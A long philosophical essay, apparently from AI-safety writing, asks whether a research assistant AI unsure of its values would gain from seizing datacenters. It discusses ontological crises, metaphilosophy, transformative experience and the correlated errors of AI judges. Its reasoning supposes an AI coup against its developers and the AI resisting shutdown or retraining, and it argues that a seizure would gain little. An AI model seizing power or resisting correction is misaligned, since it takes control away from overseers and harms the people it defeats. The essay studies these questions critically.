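Large numbers of people have also gone from danger to safety, and their values changed when they did. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart used decades of surveys from many countries to study what he called existential security, the sense that one can take survival for granted. He argued that people who grow up with it give less priority to order and economic safety, and more to freedom, self-expression and tolerance. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell reach a compatible view in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*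 (2018), arguing that people are more likely to extend moral concern beyond their own group when they face little threat from disease, violence by outsiders or scarcity, and that such threats bring back more exclusionary attitudes.

If safe people are more tolerant, that might be because fear no longer keeps them from seeing what they cared about all along, or equally because a safe childhood produces different values from a dangerous one. The evidence favours the first explanation only if people who have known both conditions would stand by the values they formed in safety, and for reasons other than comfort. On Inglehart's account, much of the change happens as younger generations with different values replace older ones, so that part of the change doesn't involve anyone clarifying the values they already had.

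Studies of poverty raise the same difficulty. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine discusses work by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir suggesting that people living in poverty tend to focus on the short term. The essay suggests that poverty may call for a different kind of reasoning, though philosophers usually count this focus as a failure of rationality. Someone preoccupied with this week's rent may still know what matters to them. The essay also lists exhaustion and vicious employers among the ordinary obstacles to acting in ways a person fully endorses. Relief from those would plausibly help a person think, but this is weak evidence that the same holds for a language model, which doesn't get tired or live in poverty.

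### Whether seizing power makes an agent safer

The safety that Inglehart, Buchanan and Powell describe comes largely from prosperity, health and public order, which people can enjoy without defeating one another. Before any attempt to seize power, the people most likely to interfere with the assistant are its developers, who also have reasons to keep it running. After a seizure, everyone who had lost power or anything else by it would have a reason to stop the assistant, which would be safe only for as long as it could hold them off.

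With enough resources, the assistant might be able to hold off its rivals. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that keeps strengthening its defences indefinitely, even though each addition protects it less than the last, because more resources are easy to get for an agent with no serious rivals. An agent that still has rivals can't count on getting them so easily, and thinking about defence leaves it less time to think about its values. Even defeating its rivals might not make it secure. Bostrom mentions that a world government unsure of its own stability might avoid technologies that would make rebellion easier, even if they had good uses. In the assistant's case, the rebels could be its own copies, if they settled on different values and each wanted to protect its own.

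A successful coup by the assistant would stop its developers from switching it off or retraining it, but would do less to prevent bad reasoning. The assistant would control everything it read, so nobody else could feed it misleading material. But its existing biases would affect what it chose to read, and the people best placed to notice them could no longer correct it. If its main worry is interruption, a much less drastic remedy is for its developers to promise to store its weights and to hear its objections before they retrain it. They might break that promise, but they would have more reason to break it if the assistant attempted a coup.

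## Conceptual insight

Someone who thinks one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another will approach a hard choice by comparing the options more and more carefully. Ruth Chang's idea that options can also be on a par gives this person a fourth possible conclusion, which they would not have reached by comparing more within the original three. They can then stop looking for the missing difference and decide which option to commit to.

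According to the main rival to premise 3, value clarification is usually limited by a lack of ideas like this one. On this view, the research assistant torn between discovery and approval has enough compute but lacks a concept that would let it answer its question or show it that the question was the wrong one. Extra copies thinking in its present terms would repeat the same reasoning. Thinking does sometimes produce new concepts, but on the rival view an agent can't reliably get them by thinking more.

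### When a better theory breaks a goal

Even an agent with a precisely stated goal can lack the concepts to apply it. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its *ontology*, its model of what the world contains and how the world behaves. If the agent adopts a better model that leaves those things out, it has an *ontological crisis* and can't pursue the goal until it works out what the goal means in the new terms. For example, an agent that uses classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, and understand temperature as the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum theory, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it no longer knows what its goal requires.

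De Blanc describes an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end, so it gives that position a value of 1 and the others 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions. Strictly speaking, it has no values for any of them, because its goal was a list of values for a four-position corridor that doesn't exist.

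De Blanc's solution is to match the new positions to the old ones. His program searches for the match that makes the two models agree as closely as possible about where each step leads and what the agent will see. A new position *n* can match several old positions, each with a probability φ(*o* | *n*), where *o* is the old position. The value of the new position is then the average of the old values, weighted by these probabilities:

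*U*new(*n*) = Σ φ(*o* | *n*) × *U*old(*o*).

The best match that the program found in ten runs was roughly this:

| New position | Matching old position |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The fifth position gets a value of 1 and the rest get 0, so the agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

The case is harder if the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four positions. De Blanc doesn't discuss this goal, but his figures give the third of the five new positions a value of about 0.5 and the fourth a value of 1, so the agent would go to the fourth. In the old corridor, the third position from the left was also the one next to the right end. In the new corridor these are two different places, and the agent never had a reason to decide which of them it cared about. The program picks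 the place next to the right end because that makes the two models' predictions fit best, but this fit is not evidence of what the agent wanted.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large ontologies. More compute could help with the second problem but not with the first, because someone still has to decide whether matching predictions is the right way to interpret a goal. He also mentions that the crisis can be avoided by giving the agent a goal about its own inputs, such as a reward signal, since a new theory doesn't change those. He finds this unsatisfactory because the people building the agent want changes in the world, and the agent might manipulate the signal instead.

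The research assistant could have the same trouble with approval. Suppose it has always thought of approval as one thing that raters give to good work, and then learns that most of its training scores came from a program that predicts raters' reactions. It now has to distinguish a high score, a rater's first reaction, and what the rater would think after understanding the work. If it considers another million cases without drawing this distinction, each will be unclear in the same way. Once it does, part of its conflict between discovery and approval may disappear, because discovery might compete with high scores but not with the approval of people who understand the work.

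The assistant would need very little thinking to draw this distinction after learning how its training worked, so an agent can sometimes resolve an ontological crisis with little compute. Physicists could use thermometers to test their answer to what temperature corresponds to in quantum theory, but the assistant has no comparable way to test whether it has correctly interpreted its own wish for approval.

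### Wei Dai on how philosophy makes progress

If an agent needs new concepts to clarify its values, it would help to know how philosophers come up with them. Wei Dai argues that we don't understand this well. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (metaphilosophy is the study of how philosophy works), he describes philosophy as what people do with confusing questions when they have no established method for answering them. Philosophy is general enough to have helped establish the methods of science and logic, but it is so slow that people have worked on some of its problems for thousands of years without reaching final solutions.

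Wei Dai contrasts philosophy with mathematics, where a proof can settle a dispute. In philosophy, people can object to an argument and others can reply to the objection, and possibly no fixed number of rounds is enough to settle every question. Someone who stops after 100 rounds can't tell whether the next one would have changed the answer.

Wei Dai suggests that philosophy may take so long because its problems have a high computational complexity, which would be a reason to want more compute. He also divides philosophical reasoning into three activities, and compute doesn't help equally with all of them. Thinkers propose new ideas, evaluate the ideas they have, and change in response, which affects what they propose next and how they evaluate it. Compute clearly helps with evaluation, because many copies of an agent can evaluate many arguments at once. He is less hopeful about training AI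 to do the other two, because there are few examples of people having new philosophical ideas for it to learn from, and nobody can observe the changes inside a philosopher's mind.

He worries about AI that imitates human philosophers. The assistant doesn't need to imitate anyone, because it already has some way of proposing ideas and changing in response to them. But it can't assume that this way is good, and running more copies wouldn't improve it.

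Four years later, Wei Dai (2023), in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, reported that he was not making much progress by himself and that almost nobody else was working on the problem. It is therefore hard to tell whether progress is lacking because metaphilosophy is very difficult or because hardly anyone has tried. A commenter on the post suspects that there is no right way to do philosophy, just as there may be no right preferences. If so, no amount of compute would help the assistant find one.

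In a 2026 conversation, Wei Dai and Forethought discussed whether the wisdom of the most advanced AIs will inevitably lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. An AI with this gap would be in the position the rival view describes, able to run a datacenter superbly but with no better idea than we have of how to settle what it values.

### Philosophy as an ordinary science

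The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks philosophy is much less unusual than this. According to *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026), he regards it as a science that differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. On his view, thousands of researchers advance it in small steps, without depending on rare flashes of genius. If he is right, AIs that can automate mathematics and science should be able to automate philosophy too, with many copies working on small problems at the same time. Premise 3 would then be more plausible, because more copies would produce more ideas.

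Williamson's advice for doing this work, as *Must Do “Must Do Better” Better* (2025) summarises it, is to prefer precision to profundity and, where possible, build formal models whose predictions people can test. An agent that followed this advice could make some of its philosophical work easier to check.

The writer who drew out these implications for AI nevertheless thinks Wei Dai is more likely to be right. One commenter supports Wei Dai's view by arguing that we understand the methods of philosophy much less well than those of mathematics and science, which would be odd if philosophy were an ordinary science. Mathematicians have logic and set theory, which make precise what counts as a proof. Scientists have *Solomonoff induction*, an idealized method of prediction that gives more weight to simpler explanations of the data. Both are imperfect, but philosophers have nothing comparable.

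This objection doesn't show that an agent needs a theory of philosophy before it can have good ideas. Mathematicians proved theorems for about two thousand years before anyone fully formalized what a proof was. The lack of a formal theory matters more when the agent has to tell its good ideas from its bad ones.

In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, Clay and Ontiveros describe how ordinary effort could produce new concepts. They note that people often reach a new thought by relating two concepts in a new way, as when someone combined justice with effective altruism to get "effective justice". An AI tool could go through the possible combinations and help philosophers pick the useful ones.

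Generating the combinations would be easy. A list of 1,000 concepts contains about 166 million sets of three. If a person would need one minute to consider each set, Agent-4's 300,000 copies in *AI 2027*, thinking at about fifty times human speed, could consider them all in about 11 minutes on the computers they already had. Recognising which combinations are worth having is the hard part. Clay and Ontiveros expect people to do much of that, since they are writing about tools for human philosophers and set aside AIs that do philosophy themselves.

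### What more effort buys

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The paper also estimated that total US research effort has to double every 13 years to keep economic growth constant.

More effort therefore produces more ideas, but new ideas keep getting harder to find. If ideas about values became harder to find at the same rate, 1,000 times the effort (about ten doublings) would offset 130 years of rising difficulty. That would be a substantial benefit to an agent considering a seizure. However, Bloom and his colleagues studied fields in which people can measure success, such as by chip density or crop yields, so a chip designer soon finds out if an idea is bad.

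Philosophers have no such measure, and the closest substitute is agreement among themselves. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015), David Chalmers argues that philosophers have not converged on the truth about the big questions of their field, certainly not as much as scientists have in theirs. The PhilPapers surveys are consistent with this. Chalmers thinks that philosophical arguments tend to produce more sophisticated disagreement, because someone who dislikes a conclusion can usually reject one of the premises without giving up much. He accepts that philosophy makes progress, since philosophers can come to understand the possible positions much better without agreeing on one.

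Chalmers's point is also a problem for the rival view, because it suggests that new concepts can give an agent more to settle. The idea of parity, for example, adds a fourth way for two options to compare. Once the assistant has distinguished three kinds of approval, it has to decide how much it cares about each. A lack of concepts may be one limit on value clarification, but not every new concept brings an agent closer to an answer.

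### Proofs and the problem of checking

Recent AI mathematics is the best evidence that more compute can produce insight. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Next Web reported that one of the results concerns the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors, and mathematicians have had little time to examine them. Still, difficult proofs often need new ideas as well as long calculations. If even a modest share of these results are correct and new, it is hard to argue that more compute can't produce insight.

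But mathematicians have a very good way of rejecting bad ideas. If one in a million attempts at a proof succeeds, an agent that makes ten million attempts can expect about ten correct proofs, and a computer can throw out the rest.

Suppose instead that the agent is looking for an insight about its values. One attempt in a million is again good, but the agent has to rely on its own judgment, and it accepts every good idea and 1% of the bad ones. After ten million attempts, it has accepted about ten good ideas and 100,000 bad ones. With 100 times the compute, it would accept about 1,000 good ideas and ten million bad ones, so about one accepted idea in 10,000 would still be good. If the agent had better judgment and accepted only one bad idea in ten million, the original ten million attempts would give it about ten good ideas and one bad one. These numbers are invented, but they show why an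 agent might gain much more from better judgment than from more attempts.

Formal proof can't supply that judgment, because a proof checker only confirms that a conclusion follows from its premises. The assistant could start from the premise that discovery always outweighs approval and prove in Lean that it should finish work nobody will read. A copy could start from the opposite premise and prove the opposite conclusion. Both proofs would pass, and the assistant still wouldn't know which premise to accept. It can check some claims about its values, such as whether two principles contradict each other, but that doesn't settle how much weight to give discovery.

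People don't have a good test for philosophical work in general either. According to the AI Impacts essay *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, the main obstacle to expanding or automating this work is the lack of a working definition of philosophy and wisdom.

Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic, because he thinks good philosophy is easier to recognise than to produce. Many people can see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit did excellent work that they couldn't have done themselves. Human philosophers could therefore train AIs to be somewhat better at philosophy than humans are. Those AIs could then judge and improve the next generation, and so on.

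A reader who commented on this proposal at Forethought asked why we should think that recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it. Forethought's Fin Moorhouse, hosting Bentham's Bulldog on a podcast, doubted that AIs judging one another in this way would work well enough. Small errors could add up. If each generation had a 95% chance of improving on the last, the chance of 20 improvements in a row would be only 36%. A skilled philosopher can also be wrong. Bentham's Bulldog grants that an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian might be equally good philosophers. An assistant trained in this way might become equally brilliant at arguing for discovery and for approval.

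### Research without an automatic score

Working out one's values is more like open-ended research than like proving a theorem, because it isn't clear in advance what would count as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the data that a certain type of model receives. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing for experiments. One author from each paper then reviewed the agent's work.

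The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses were much like the authors' own, and the authors found a few minor results interesting. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. One reviewer objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after testing a few that failed.

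Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so they were not short of compute. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small, inconclusive tests, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats. Given this behaviour, a bigger budget would probably have made little difference.

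It is less clear what the agents did lack, because the researchers disagree about whether the failures came from a lack of creativity, poor judgment or a tendency to get stuck on an early conclusion. Only a lack of creativity is clearly a lack of conceptual insight. An agent with poor judgment might have had a good idea and rejected it, and it could do the same when thinking about its values.

The experiment also bears on whether good work is easier to recognise than to produce. The AI reviewers raised many of the same problems as the human experts, although they mixed the serious ones with minor complaints. This suggests AI could recognise weaknesses the agents couldn't fix, but both papers were poor, so an AI reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

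The evidence is also limited because Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had similar problems, but the researchers plan to test newer models, which may do better. OpenAI's mathematical results came from a different model, which may explain some of the contrast. Even so, the two results fit a pattern in which AI does best where it can easily test an attempt and has more trouble where it has to judge for itself whether an idea is good.

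### Choosing a way of reasoning by its record

Bentham's Bulldog describes a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman for getting around the problem of checking. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways, for instance by giving more weight to intuitions or to simple theories. They would then test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and trust the best performers on questions whose answers nobody can check.

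This would probably remove some bad habits. An AI that ignores evidence against its favourite theory should do badly at forecasting, and the same habit would damage its thinking about values. The assistant could also forecast what it would conclude after reading certain books or talking to certain people, which would be a real help if it already had an idealization procedure it trusted.

However, two AIs could do equally well on every checkable question and still reason differently about values. One might give up a moral principle whenever it conflicted with a strong reaction to a particular case, while the other might keep the principle and dismiss the reaction. Neither habit would affect their forecasts of the weather or elections, so the test couldn't show which AI to trust on values. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that the best ways of reasoning may differ between checkable questions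 and questions about values.

In the comments at Forethought, he suggests also testing the AIs on philosophical questions whose answers we are already confident of. This would help with easy cases, such as whether pointless agony is bad, but a commenter points out that it leaves open which method we should use to decide that an answer is right. The commenter would also ask whether the AIs' basic rules of reasoning seem plausible in their own right. That question is sensible, but answering it takes the same kind of philosophical judgment that the test was supposed to provide.

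The assistant could try a small version of Shulman's proposal with the resources it is allowed to use, by telling copies of itself to reason in different ways and scoring their forecasts. Training several separate superintelligences would take far more compute, and seizing compute might make that possible. But if the best forecasters disagreed about how to weigh discovery against approval, the assistant couldn't use their forecasting records to choose between them.

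## Experience and exchange with others

Someone choosing between two jobs can compare them on paper for months and still learn more from a week in each. An hour with a friend who disagrees may also help more than another month of comparing. Likewise, the research assistant torn between discovery and approval could have enough compute and good concepts, and still need to live with each value for a while or hear from people who see its conflict differently.

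### What only experience can teach

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it and love it, but they say that a human can't understand what it is like. You can't choose by comparing the two lives from the inside, because you don't know what being a vampire is like. Your friends' enthusiasm doesn't settle the choice either, since they now have the preferences of vampires.

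Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches you what something is like and you couldn't have learned that any other way. Her everyday example is tasting durian, a fruit that some people love and others find repulsive. If you have never tasted it, you can't choose between durian and pineapple based on which taste you prefer. An experience is *personally transformative* if it changes you deeply, for example by changing your core preferences. Having a first child can be transformative in both ways, and so can getting a cochlear implant if you were born deaf. Paul thinks you should make such choices based on whether you want to discover who you will become.

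If a year devoted to discovery would be like this for the assistant, it can't learn beforehand what the year would be worth to it, however long it spends on the comparison. It is unclear how far this applies to an AI, since nobody knows whether language models have experiences. The assistant could still change in the personal sense if it kept notes or continued to be trained during the year and ended up with preferences it hadn't predicted.

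Several philosophers think Paul underestimates how much we can know about a transformative experience in advance. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) that people can estimate the value of such an experience before they have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes some ways of getting partial knowledge. Elizabeth Harman suggests drawing on similar experiences, such as caring for a much younger sibling before having a child. Amy Kind suggests that someone with a good imagination could build on the experience of babysitting to imagine parenthood. Neither method helps much with something like gaining a new sense.

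Other people's reports can help too, but Sarah Moss points out a limit. If half of all people who give birth call the experience miraculous, you might give yourself a 50% chance of finding it so. But if only 10% of those who decline an epidural call it miraculous, you can't rely on the 50% unless you know you will have one. The assistant would run into this problem constantly, because most of the reports it has come from humans, and it could be an exception to almost any of them.

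Unlike a person, the assistant can have a copy of itself spend the year on discovery and report back. Because the copy started out identical, the assistant has much less reason to think that its own reaction would be different. But like the happy vampires, the copy may praise a life because that life has changed what it prefers. Its report would be good evidence of how the assistant would feel after such a year, but weaker evidence of whether the assistant should want to feel that way.

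### Testing values by living them

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society should allow "experiments of living", so that people can find out in practice what different ways of life are worth. In a 1991 article on this idea, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson reads Mill's youth as one of these experiments. His father brought him up on Jeremy Bentham's theory that pleasure is the only good and only its amount matters. At twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about. He realised that he wouldn't, and became depressed. Reading Wordsworth's poetry helped him recover.

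According to Anderson, Bentham's theory couldn't make sense of either Mill's breakdown or his recovery. The experience therefore gave Mill evidence against the theory that he wouldn't have found by checking it for consistency. He later held that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount. As an experiment, Mill's experience had one subject and no control group, and his depression might have had another cause, such as overwork. The assistant could run a better experiment by having some copies put discovery first for a year and others put approval first.

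Elijah Millgram's *Practical Induction* (1997) gives a general account of how this kind of learning could work. Millgram argues that practical reasoning includes learning what to want, by generalising from particular cases in which something turned out to matter. On the usual view, it only finds ways to get what one already wants. Pleasure and displeasure serve roughly as observations. If the assistant finishes three proofs that nobody will read and each seems worth having finished, it has some reason to expect the same of a fourth. New information can undermine this inference. The assistant might discover, for example, that the proofs seemed worthwhile because a rater had once praised that branch of mathematics.

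Even if Mill had wanted happiness all along and only learned what produced it, as a defender of the usual picture could argue, he learned it by living, so he had still lacked experience. A more serious worry is that an AI may not have anything that works as pleasure does in Millgram's account. The assistant's training rewarded it for approval, so a strong pull towards approval may be evidence of little besides that training. If it does have trustworthy reactions, more compute could help it generalise from them, but could not give it reactions to things it has never done.

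### Why nobody can have every relevant experience

Idealization procedures based on full information, such as Railton's, require something like an agent having all the relevant experiences and then deciding. David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) object that no single standpoint can include all these experiences, because each one changes how the person takes in the next.

Sobel gives the example of an Amish person whose experience of her life depends partly on not knowing what other lives her society offers. An adviser who has already spent years in a modern city can't find out what that life is like by moving to an Amish farm. If the adviser instead forgot each life before starting the next and got all the memories back at the end, they would return to a mind that had never held them all at once, and nobody knows whether it would judge the lives well. Rosati adds that we experience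 a life through a particular character, with its own concerns. Someone who had taken on all those characters might be so unlike you that you could reasonably ask why their preferences should count as yours.

Copies remove some of this difficulty, since one can live on the farm while another lives in the city. The difficulty returns when their reports have to be compared. A copy that lived neither life is like the human listening to vampires. A copy that lived one may favour it for that reason, and the judgment of a copy that lived both may depend on which came first. Trying every order soon becomes impractical, because ten experiences can come in 3,628,800 orders. If the experiences involve real raters, each copy also needs its own raters, which extra computers don't supply.

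Sobel and Rosati therefore cast doubt on any plan to settle one's values by collecting experiences until none are missing, but a practical agent can aim for less. Mill learned from only a few months of misery that something was wrong with Bentham's theory, but not which theory was right.

### Abolition and the people it affected

Moral learning by whole societies offers evidence about exchange. In one of the largest cases, the belief that people have a right not to be slaves spread over nearly the whole world during the nineteenth century. In *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, Anderson (2013) asks how we can know that this was learning and not merely change, without assuming that our present beliefs are correct. She answers, there and in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), that we should look at how people changed their minds. If they corrected a bias, or tried a new way of living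 and learned from it, we have a reason to trust the result.

Private moral reasoning has a poor record in the history of abolition. Anderson (2015) finds that traditional arguments, including the Golden Rule of treating others as you would want them to treat you, did little against biases rooted in racism and social power. In a 2014 lecture on Britain's abolition of slavery, she gives more of the credit to *contention*, in which people press their claims on others through petitions, boycotts and revolts. Enslaved people took part, including in a major rebellion that broke out in Jamaica at the end of 1831. Parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire in 1833.

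The exchange continued after emancipation. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) describes how people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States had to work out what free labour would be. The freed people's disputes over its terms were critical in shaping what freedom came to mean. Planters generally wanted them to keep working on the plantations for wages, while many of the freed people wanted their own land. Someone who had thought about slavery by themselves, or had talked only to planters, might not have realised there was a question about what free labour should be.

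One case can't show how much contention contributed to the change in views about slavery. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Brown notes that enslaved people in many civilisations attacked slavery from time to time, but that lasting and successful moral advocacy against it began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. Resistance by those affected was evidently not enough by itself. Slavery's defenders may also have given in to pressure without learning anything. Millgram (2014) observes in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* that people who have merely accommodated themselves to others tend to return to their old views when the pressure ends, as some couples do after a divorce. Most people have not returned to defending slavery, which is some evidence that the change was more than accommodation.

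How much experience and exchange with others matter to the assistant depends on what it turns out to care about. If its values concern other people, those people may know things about its choices that it would never learn by itself. An assistant that cared only about mathematics would learn much less from the history of abolition.

### Reasoning alone and in company

The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in 2011 that human reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and judge others' arguments. On this theory, someone reasoning alone tends to find support for what they already think, while people who disagree will catch each other's mistakes.

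Some of their evidence comes from a puzzle about four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and you have to choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, but many people choose A and 4. When David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a puzzle of this type in 1998, 9% of those working alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. If groups had succeeded only when at least one member could have solved the puzzle alone, we would expect about 40% of them to succeed. Discussion therefore seems to have helped some groups solve a puzzle that none of their members would have solved alone.

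This puzzle has a correct answer that most people accept once someone explains it, but a conflict between discovery and approval may have no such answer. People who already agree can also talk one another into a more extreme version of their opinion. The benefit of discussion comes from disagreement, so an agent discussing its values with its own copies may not benefit much.

In a thought experiment by Millgram, a scientist who wants to automate his research builds a supercomputer, but it can't even make its textbooks consistent, because the task is computationally intractable. So he builds many small robots, each with a limited set of beliefs and goals. Each robot searches its set for contradictions and investigates the ones it finds, which leads to discoveries. When no contradictions remain, the robot has reached reflective equilibrium and stops. To the scientist, this means that the robot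 has nothing left to drive its research, although philosophers usually treat reflective equilibrium as a sign of success.

Millgram suggests restarting the robot by giving it some beliefs from its neighbours, the robots that agree with it about most things. These beliefs have to be new to it, since only new ones can contradict something. If all the neighbours were exact copies in the same state, they would have no new beliefs to give it. Millgram doesn't claim to know that the method works. The scientist would have to experiment, and would need a way to tell good results from bad ones.

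### How many opinions 300,000 copies have

Statisticians have a formula for how much a group's opinions are worth when its members tend to make the same mistakes. Let *r* be the average correlation between two members' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the members always go wrong together. The average of *n* independent opinions has 1/*n* of the variance of a single opinion. With correlated errors, the fraction is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* instead. Turning this upside down gives the number of independent opinions that would be equally informative:

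*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The 300,000 copies of Agent-4 in *AI 2027* would count as almost exactly two independent copies if their errors correlated at *r* = 0.5. Nine copies would already count as 1.8, and no number of copies could count as more than 1/*r*, which is two in this case. At *r* = 0.1 the 300,000 copies would count as about ten, and at *r* = 0.01 as about 100.

Nobody has measured *r* for copies of one model reflecting on their values, but researchers have measured it for AI systems judging questions with known answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same ability would almost never be wrong when they all agreed. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation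 from 0.39 to 0.46. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of AI judges to check labels for online shopping.

| Judges | Number | Average correlation | Count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Judge configurations (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
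| Five smaller open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Most of these judges are different models, and copies of one model should be more alike. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Hossain and colleagues found 0.36 to 0.39 for two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training. A value of 0.5 is therefore a reasonable guess for copies with somewhat different histories.

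Better models don't seem to be more independent of one another. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

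Some results suggest otherwise. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an older experiment in which voting over several attempts by a single model raised its score on school mathematics by 17.9 points, which would be surprising if the attempts nearly always failed together. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that voting can succeed despite correlated errors because a calculation can go wrong in many ways, so the wrong votes are split among different answers. The assistant can't count on this when it asks its copies whether discovery or approval matters more, because with only two possible answers, all the mistaken copies give the same one.

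The formula also covers only votes, whereas a copy that finds a good argument can show it to the others. A group of 300,000 copies may be far better than two at finding such arguments, but the other copies still have to recognise them as good. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered 98.4% of the questions correctly, but a majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model.

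A related worry is that models don't produce very different ideas in the first place. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked models open-ended questions, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each question from every model. They then measured how similar the answers were, on a scale where two unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82.

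Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same question will look fairly similar. Even among pairs that expressed different ideas, between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8 for similarity. The original study also had no human answers for comparison. Its pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, though, so some of the effect remains. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own data, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. But they also found many rarer metaphors, and changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. The assistant could therefore get more variety from its copies by prompting them differently. These studies measure how similar the answers are, not how often they are wrong together.

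If the assistant wants independent opinions, it should look for different minds before it makes more copies. In Hossain and colleagues' data, six leading models counted as 1.9 independent judges, and adding five smaller, less accurate models raised this to 3.8. But the three best models voted more accurately by themselves than the mixed group did, so a more independent group isn't always more accurate. Humans may also help, since Kohli estimates that a panel of people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 judges on the same questions, assuming the people are interchangeable. The assistant could use a seized datacenter to train models that differed from it, but many different minds already exist, and it can consult some of them without seizing anything.

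### Simulated lives and simulated critics

An agent with enough compute might not need the real world to gain experience or exchange ideas with others. It could simulate ten years as a mathematician, or simulate a critic who grew up on the other side of the world, and run either simulation thousands of times faster than real time. If that worked, compute could replace real experience and exchange, and premise 3 would be much more plausible.

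A simulation contains only what its maker can model or generate, but it can still surprise its maker. Chess programs find moves their programmers would never have thought of, because nobody can follow the rules through millions of positions in their head. A simulated critic could likewise point out a consequence of the assistant's principles that the assistant had missed.

Simulated people reproduce their maker's mistakes. Suppose an assistant believes that its raters care only about being right, when they also care about understanding the work. If it builds 1,000 simulated raters from this belief, all of them will accept a correct proof that they can't follow, and the assistant won't notice the mistake. A complaint from one real rater could reveal it. A language model may simulate raters better, because it has learned many things from people's writing that no explicit theory contains. But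 if a single model plays all 1,000 raters, they will probably share its blind spots. *SynthAVE* found that a new prompt for the same family of models added little compared with a new family.

A detailed copy of a real person's brain would avoid some of these mistakes, since it could include features nobody understood. Most of the new information would come from that person, and the compute would only make use of it. The agent would still need people to copy, and the copies would know nothing about what had happened to everyone else since they were made.

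Simulated people may also have moral claims, and an agent that doesn't yet know what it values can't assume that they don't matter. If a simulated person can grieve for a friend in enough detail to teach the agent something about grief, the grief may be real. Bostrom calls wrongs against such minds *mind crime*. Anderson thinks people learned from the history of slavery, but to learn the same things from a simulation, an agent might have to create slaves. It could use a cruder simulation in which nobody could suffer, but in choosing what to leave out, it might omit what it needed to learn.

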